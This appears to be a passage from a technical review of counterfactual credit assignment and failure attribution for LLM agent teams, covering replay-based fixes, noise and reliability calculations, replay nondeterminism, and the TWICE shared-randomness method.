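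*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) accounts for luck by rerunning an agent with and without a proposed fix. A model reads a failed run by a single agent that handles refunds and stock for a simulated shop, then chooses one step and writes a replacement action. The agent continues from that step five times with the replacement and five times with its original action, and the model's score is the replacement's success rate minus the original's. Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models, with 51.3 points on 62 failures, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Restarting at a random step with the original action succeeded 27.7% of the time, presumably because a restart before the mistake gives the agent another chance to avoid it.

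More than one answer can pass this test. In one failure, nine models rewrote an email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, up from one of five with the original email. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised its successes from none to three. Scoring against a single labelled step would have counted one of these repairs as wrong. GPT-6 Astra chose the step that the other models favoured on 87% of the failures, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth at repairing them.

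### Changing the meaning of an action

Continuations from a changed step show what the agents would typically do next. A developer may instead want to know what would have happened in this particular run, with the same luck. One way to define that is to treat the choice of each token as

$$x=\arg\max_v\,(\lambda_v+U_v),$$

where $\lambda_v$ is the model's score for token $v$ and $U_v$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, which reproduces the model's usual probabilities. A token-level counterfactual works out which noise could have produced the observed token, changes the context and chooses again with that noise.

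*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) argues that reusing the sampling noise can produce misleading counterfactuals. In its example, an agent in an adventure game meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. The counterfactual is what the agent would have done if it had met a lion, but in that scene option 2 means facing the animal. Reusing the noise makes the token "2" more likely, so the counterfactual predicts that the agent would face the lion, even though it was cautious with the bear. A checker that replies with a number would cause the same problem if 1 meant "approve" in one prompt and "reject" in another.

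Their method applies the counterfactual to the action's meaning, which they call its abstraction. It infers the noise behind the observed meaning, here "cautious", and uses that noise to predict the meaning in the new scene. It then chooses among the actions with that meaning in proportion to the agent's own probabilities. Suppose the agent would normally face the lion 40% of the time, take one cautious option 45% of the time, and take another 15% of the time. If its caution with the bear raises the chance of caution with the lion from 60% to 90%, the two cautious options rise to 67.5% and 22.5%, and facing the lion falls to 10%.

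Pona and colleagues compared token-level and meaning-level counterfactuals on short biographies written by GPT-2 XL, an old, small model, after altering it to write about women instead of men. The person's most likely profession changed in 40% of the token-level counterfactuals and 4% of the meaning-level ones. A large gap was to be expected, because the meaning-level method had to preserve the profession. They didn't test teams of agents or failure attribution, and someone still has to choose which meaning to preserve.

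Training doesn't require any of this. Pona and colleagues prove that averaging their counterfactuals over all the noise that might have occurred gives the agent's ordinary behaviour in the new context, which fresh sampling already provides.

### Cause and fault

An agent can cause a failure without being at fault. In the planner-and-checker run, the team would also have succeeded if the solver had ignored the plan and written 47. But the solver carried out the plan with correct arithmetic, so if that was its job, it made no mistake. Who&When's definition excludes the solver only because it covers only mistakes, and someone has to decide what counts as a mistake before testing any counterfactual. That decision depends on each agent's role and what it could have known.

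Several agents can be at fault at once. In one Magentic-One run that Ma and colleagues describe, the lead agent told the web-browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the web-browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Blaming only one agent would leave out the other's mistake. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that keeps different experts' attributions and their reasons, which seems a more accurate way to record such a case.

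The agent with the most credit or blame also may not be the one most worth improving. In the team with the weak checker, the checker's approval got a credit of only −0.10, the smallest loss of the three, because the checker nearly always approves wrong answers. But a perfect checker would raise the team's success rate from 64% to 100%, while a perfect planner would raise it only to 82%. Any measure that compares an agent with its own usual behaviour will assign too little blame to an agent that usually performs badly.

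Failure attribution examines only failed runs, so it also misses faults that did no harm. A checker that approves every answer without reading it looks fine whenever the solver is right. To find out how good the checker is, a developer has to give it answers known to be wrong and count how many it catches.

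## How accurate credit estimates are

A program can check an answer against a key, but there is no key for the credit a planner's message deserves. Even the experts who labelled failed runs were often unsure. Zhang argues in a survey of credit assignment that any such key would rest on assumptions. The credit of a message depends on which alternatives it is compared with, how the later agents behave and how the result is scored. Once a developer has settled those choices, the credit has a definite value, the average over infinitely many continuations. An estimate from a few continuations can then be judged by how far it is likely to be from that average.

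### Two tests without an answer key

Suppose the planner writes four plans for one problem, and the solver answers four times after each. The split-half test separates the odd-numbered answers from the even-numbered ones and ranks the four plans by success rate within each half. It then computes the rank correlation between the two halves, which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If the plans have success rates of 1, 1, ½ and 0 in one half and 1, ½, ½ and 0 in the other, the rank correlation is 0.83. The method's split-half reliability is the average of this correlation over many decision points.

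The other test compares the estimate with a reference, a larger set of fresh continuations from the same plans. The continuations have to be fresh because an estimate always agrees to some extent with the data that produced it.

Both tests detect noise better than bias. If every restart loses a file that an earlier agent had edited, the two halves will agree with each other and with the reference, even though all three are wrong. Comparing rankings also misses any error that shifts every credit at a decision point by the same amount, such as the one caused by deleting an agent.

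### Four continuations against a trained critic

Chen and colleagues, who developed C3, ran the reference test on their two-agent mathematics team with an untrained Qwen3-4B. They collected 500 decision points, each with four plans and four continuations per plan. They trained a small critic on 400 of these points to score each plan and used the other 100 for testing, with 16 fresh continuations per plan as the reference.

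| Estimate | Rank correlation with the reference |
|---|---|
| Trained critic | 0.29 |
| C3, four continuations per plan | 0.69 |
| A second reference, 16 continuations per plan | 0.73 |

The reference is noisy, so even a large estimate correlates with it imperfectly, as the last row shows. C3 comes close to that correlation with a quarter as many continuations. The rows cover slightly different decision points because a point drops out if an estimate gives all four plans the same value. On the 75 points where both kinds of estimate could rank the plans, the correlations were 0.70 for C3 and 0.76 for the second reference.

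The critic needs no continuations once it is trained. It still scored below C3 when Chen and colleagues retrained it on two and four times as many continuations as the original 400 decision points provided. The upper end of its 95% interval never exceeded 0.45, while the lower end of C3's was 0.59. They didn't try a larger critic.

### How much noise one credit contains

The noise in C3's credits follows from a short calculation. Let $n$ be the number of messages at a decision point and $c$ the number of continuations of each, so the point uses $B=nc$ continuations. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the reward from one continuation to the next after the same message, and suppose it is equal for all the messages. A message's average reward then has a noise variance of $\sigma^2/c$. Its baseline averages the $(n-1)c$ continuations of the other messages, so the baseline's noise variance is $\sigma^2/((n-1)c)$.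 The two are independent, so their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat A_j)=\frac{\sigma^2}{c}+\frac{\sigma^2}{(n-1)c}=\frac{\sigma^2n}{c(n-1)}=\frac{\sigma^2n^2}{B(n-1)}.$$

In the earlier comparison of two plans, the solver's observed success rates were ¾ and ¼. If those were the true rates, $\sigma^2$ would be ¾ × ¼ = 0.1875 for both plans. With $n=2$ and $B=8$, the variance is

$$\frac{0.1875\times 4}{8\times 1}\approx0.094,$$

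and the standard deviation is about 0.31. The right plan's credit of +0.5 is therefore only 1.6 standard deviations above zero. Halving the noise would take 16 continuations of each plan.

Dividing the same eight continuations among four plans would raise the standard deviation to 0.35, because each plan would get only two. For a fixed number of continuations, the formula always gives the lowest standard deviation with two messages, but two messages allow only one pairwise comparison, while four allow six.

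The formula treats the sampled messages as fixed, so it leaves out the random variation in which alternatives the planner writes. This variation matters when estimating a message's advantage over the planner's usual behaviour, but not when ranking the sampled messages. If the planner wrote each of the two plans half the time, it would add 0.0625 to the variance and raise the standard deviation to about 0.40.

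The formula for the noise in credit estimates has no term for the number of agents. Across six workflows with 2 to 10 decision points, Chen and colleagues observed noise between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted value. For the last agent in a chain, the noise is zero if a program checks the answer, because the same answer always gets the same score.

### Why the ranking fades in a ten-agent chain

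But C3's reliability falls sharply in longer chains. Chen and colleagues measured it at the first decision point of each workflow, always using four messages and four continuations per message. In the table, the signal $S$ is the variance of the messages' true values, and the noise $N$ is the variance of an average over four continuations. Each half of the split-half test has only two continuations per message, so its noise is $2N$, and the two halves should correlate at about $S/(S+2N)$.

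| Workflow | Decision points | Signal | Noise | Predicted reliability | Measured reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 2 | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Three-agent chain | 3 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 4 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Five-agent chain | 5 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
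| Ten-agent chain | 10 | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

From the shortest chain to the longest, the noise roughly doubles, but the signal shrinks by a factor of about 25. The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, and every later agent also receives the original, so the choice of restatement barely changes the success rate. The reliability of 0.01 was measured only for this first message, so it doesn't mean that C3 would fail at every point in the chain. A later message, such as the one that corrects the solution, may matter much more.

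The number of steps can't fully explain the difference in reliability. When the same two agents take two turns each, the workflow has four decision points and a reliability of 0.46, well above the three-agent chain's 0.16. Reliability depends on how much the first message can still change the result and how much the result varies after it. However, the 0.46 comes from a smaller share of the problems, because only 163 of the 500 decision points could be ranked, compared with 326 for the two-agent chain. At many of the others, the team probably always succeeded or always failed.

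A developer would need about 65 continuations for each message at the start of the ten-agent chain before the signal was as large as the noise, but only one or two in the two-agent chain.

Even then, the ranking may improve less than the variances suggest. By the same reasoning, two references with 16 continuations per plan in the two-agent chain should have a correlation of 0.93, but the measured correlation was 0.73. This is probably partly because a large sample can give different scores to plans with almost equal success rates. If three plans succeed 16 times out of 16 and the fourth succeeds 15 times, the fourth ranks last, but another sample could easily rank them differently.

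### Rereading a text gives slightly different numbers

All of these restarts assume that a model rereading a recorded text is in the same state as the model that wrote it, which is only approximately true. A model processes text one token at a time when writing, but in large blocks when rereading. This can change the order in which the computer adds the same numbers, and because it rounds after each addition, the totals can differ slightly. When two next tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks.

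Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how this affects credit. The experiments assigned credit to single tokens, rather than whole messages, in single models solving primary-school mathematics problems. At points where the model was nearly undecided, Matteson replaced the chosen token with the runner-up, ran several continuations from each token, and took the difference in success rate as the credit. Matteson repeated each measurement three times with identical random seeds, twice from the stored intermediate results and once from the reread text.

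In the main experiment, the sign of the credit (positive, negative or zero) differed between the two runs from stored results for 15.1% of tokens. After rereading, this rose to 33.8%. These percentages exclude tokens with zero credit in all three runs. Across six setups, rereading added 14 to 28 percentage points. Most changes were to or from zero, and at most 6.2% of credits switched between positive and negative. The average shift was −0.011 (95% interval −0.029 to +0.006).

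Rereading therefore adds noise but no detectable bias. This is a small problem for C3, because its continuations use fresh random numbers and would differ anyway. It is a larger problem for methods that keep only items above a threshold. When Matteson selected tokens with a credit of at least 0.5, positive or negative, the two runs from stored results shared 84% of the tokens that either had selected. After rereading, the overlap was 68%. MALT's labels also depend on such a threshold.

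Some software can also fix the problem completely by doing the additions in the same order however the text is divided up, though this makes it somewhat slower. With that setting, all three measurements gave identical credits for all 395 tokens that Matteson tested.

### When the world has moved on

Agents with tools also change things outside the text, such as files, and a different message would have led to different changes. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) tested how long the record of a run remains valid after a change, by switching a single software-repair agent to another model partway through.

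After an early switch from a smaller model to a larger one, the agent reproduced only 3% of the recorded later actions before first departing from the record. After a switch in the other direction, it reproduced 8%. Some departures would have happened without a switch. When the same model continued from the same point, the smaller model reproduced 27% of its recorded actions and the larger model 74%, even though Gonuguntla had set both to always choose the most likely token, which should in principle make them repeat themselves exactly.

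Recorded runs also predicted results poorly. Gonuguntla predicted the outcome of each switch from complete recorded runs of the model that took over. The predictions missed all three repairs that succeeded after a switch, and the two successes they predicted didn't happen. There were only five cases, because these small models solved at most 3% of the tasks. Still, any method that changes one message and keeps the recorded replies to it also assumes that recorded behavior shows what would happen after a change.

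Chen and colleagues correctly cite this study as showing that restoring a text does not restore the world outside it, but Gonuguntla also rebuilt that world by starting a fresh copy of the computer system and rerunning the recorded commands. In 707 of 708 restarts, every command returned the same success or error code as before. Matching codes don't prove that every file was identical, but they are good evidence that this kind of system can be restored from a record of commands. The method wouldn't work for an agent that sends emails, because rerunning the command would send a second email.

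A restart can restore the text, the model's stored results or the outside environment, and Zhang's survey recommends that researchers report which of these they restored. It also recommends repeating some supposedly identical restarts to show how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

### An audit of one agent's credit

Longer tasks are a harder test than short mathematics problems. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026, not the author of the surveys) audited a single agent, running on Qwen2.5-7B, in ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects. Zhang compared the agent's action with four alternatives at each of 172 turns taken from 43 runs. Each of the five actions was continued 16 times, and the whole process was then repeated with new random numbers, for 27,520 continuations in total.

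The two sets of credits had an ordinary correlation of 0.736 but a rank correlation of only 0.330. Both correlations were 0.236 when the first set used one continuation per action, so the extra continuations raised the ordinary correlation far more than the rank correlation.

The difference makes sense if a few turns matter a lot and most matter very little. The important turns would stand out in both sets and raise the ordinary correlation, while the order of the rest would be mostly chance. Only 3 of the 172 credits had an interval that excluded zero, even though each was estimated from 80 continuations. The order of turns within a single run was more consistent, with a median rank correlation of 0.600, but Zhang could calculate it for only 29 of the 43 runs.

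The audit also tested two scores that need no continuations, comparing them with replayed credits from smaller samples with three continuations per action. One score came from a language-model judge, which labelled each turn −1, 0 or +1. Its median rank correlation with the replayed credits was 0.114, which is weak but more than chance would explain. The other score measures how likely the agent's action looks once the outcome is known. Its correlation was 0.019, too small to distinguish from zero.

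A developer might still use such scores to decide where to restart a failed run. Zhang tried this on 30 failures, using the score to choose one of four turns, the first set of continuations to choose the most promising alternative action there, and the second set to test it. With the hindsight score, the new action succeeded 8.54 percentage points more often than repeating the original action at the same turn. That gain was only 3.33 points (interval −2.08 to 13.33) larger than the gain from choosing the turn at random and then choosing an action in the same way.

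Most of the benefit may therefore have come from trying several actions and keeping the best, which would help at many turns. This reading is supported by a simpler rule, restarting where the model had been least confident in its own words, which gave exactly the same average gains. The rule chose the same turn as the hindsight score in 23 of the 30 failures.

### Giving both continuations the same luck

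Much of the noise in a credit estimate comes from comparing two continuations with different luck. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) introduces TWICE, a method that removes part of this noise by giving both continuations the same random numbers. TWICE has so far been tested only on single agents, mainly ones that answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia.

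The planner and solver example shows why this helps. In the ideal case, one random number between 0 and 1 decides both results. The solver succeeds after the right plan if the number is below 0.8, its usual success rate with that plan, and after the faulty plan if the number is below 0.4. The table compares this with using a separate random number for each result.

| Result of one pair | Credit for the right plan | Separate luck | Shared luck |
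|---|---|---|---|
| Only the right plan succeeds | +1 | 48% | 40% |
| Both succeed or both fail | 0 | 44% | 60% |
| Only the faulty plan succeeds | −1 | 8% | 0% |

The average credit is +0.4 in both columns, but sharing luck lowers the variance from 0.40 to 0.24 and eliminates the pairs with the wrong sign. In general, sharing luck multiplies the variance by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two results, here 0.4. The credit stays unbiased because each continuation, taken by itself, is still an ordinary sample from the model.

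A language model uses a set of random numbers for each token, and the two continuations soon differ in length. If they took their numbers from a single list, they would get out of step after the first extra token. TWICE instead ties each set to a turn, a line within the turn and a position within the line, so the continuations are back in step at the next line. The value of $\rho$ was 0.29 with a single list and 0.57 with TWICE's arrangement.

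Surio and colleagues checked the credit estimates for 1,036 decisions against reference values, each based on 128 rollouts. Among decisions that mattered by at least 0.05, TWICE gave the wrong sign in 6.9% of cases, compared with 21.7% for an existing method with separate luck. When they removed only the shared luck from TWICE, its error rate rose to 20.4%.

Some of that improvement comes from ties, which can't have the wrong sign. During training, 71% of the pairs tied with shared luck and 48% with separate luck. But the remaining pairs were also more accurate, with the right sign in about 76% of cases with shared luck and 58% with separate luck. The reference is also imprecise, because an average over 128 rollouts has a standard error of 0.04 if an action succeeds about half the time, so the sign of a credit near 0.05 is uncertain.

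The more accurate credit modestly improved training. Across seven sets of questions, agents running on Qwen2.5-3B answered 42.7% correctly with TWICE, 41.2% with the version that used separate luck, and 37.4% with GRPO. TWICE generated 1.7 times as much text as GRPO, but giving GRPO twice as many runs raised its score only to 38.1%.

TWICE works best when a tool returns the same result for the same request. When Surio and colleagues randomly replaced 30% of the retrieved passages, $\rho$ fell to 0.36. The credit remained unbiased, but its advantage of lower noise shrank. Small rounding differences like those Matteson measured would have a similar effect.

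In a team, the random numbers could also be tied to the agent, so that the solver would use the same ones whether it read the right plan or the faulty plan. The gain would probably depend on how different the plans were. For the search agent, $\rho$ was 0.72 for decisions that hardly mattered and 0.21 for the most important ones, because the continuations had less in common after a decision that changed a lot. Sharing random numbers would therefore mainly prevent a harmless rewording from receiving a large credit by chance, and would do less to make the comparison between a very good plan and a very bad one more precise.
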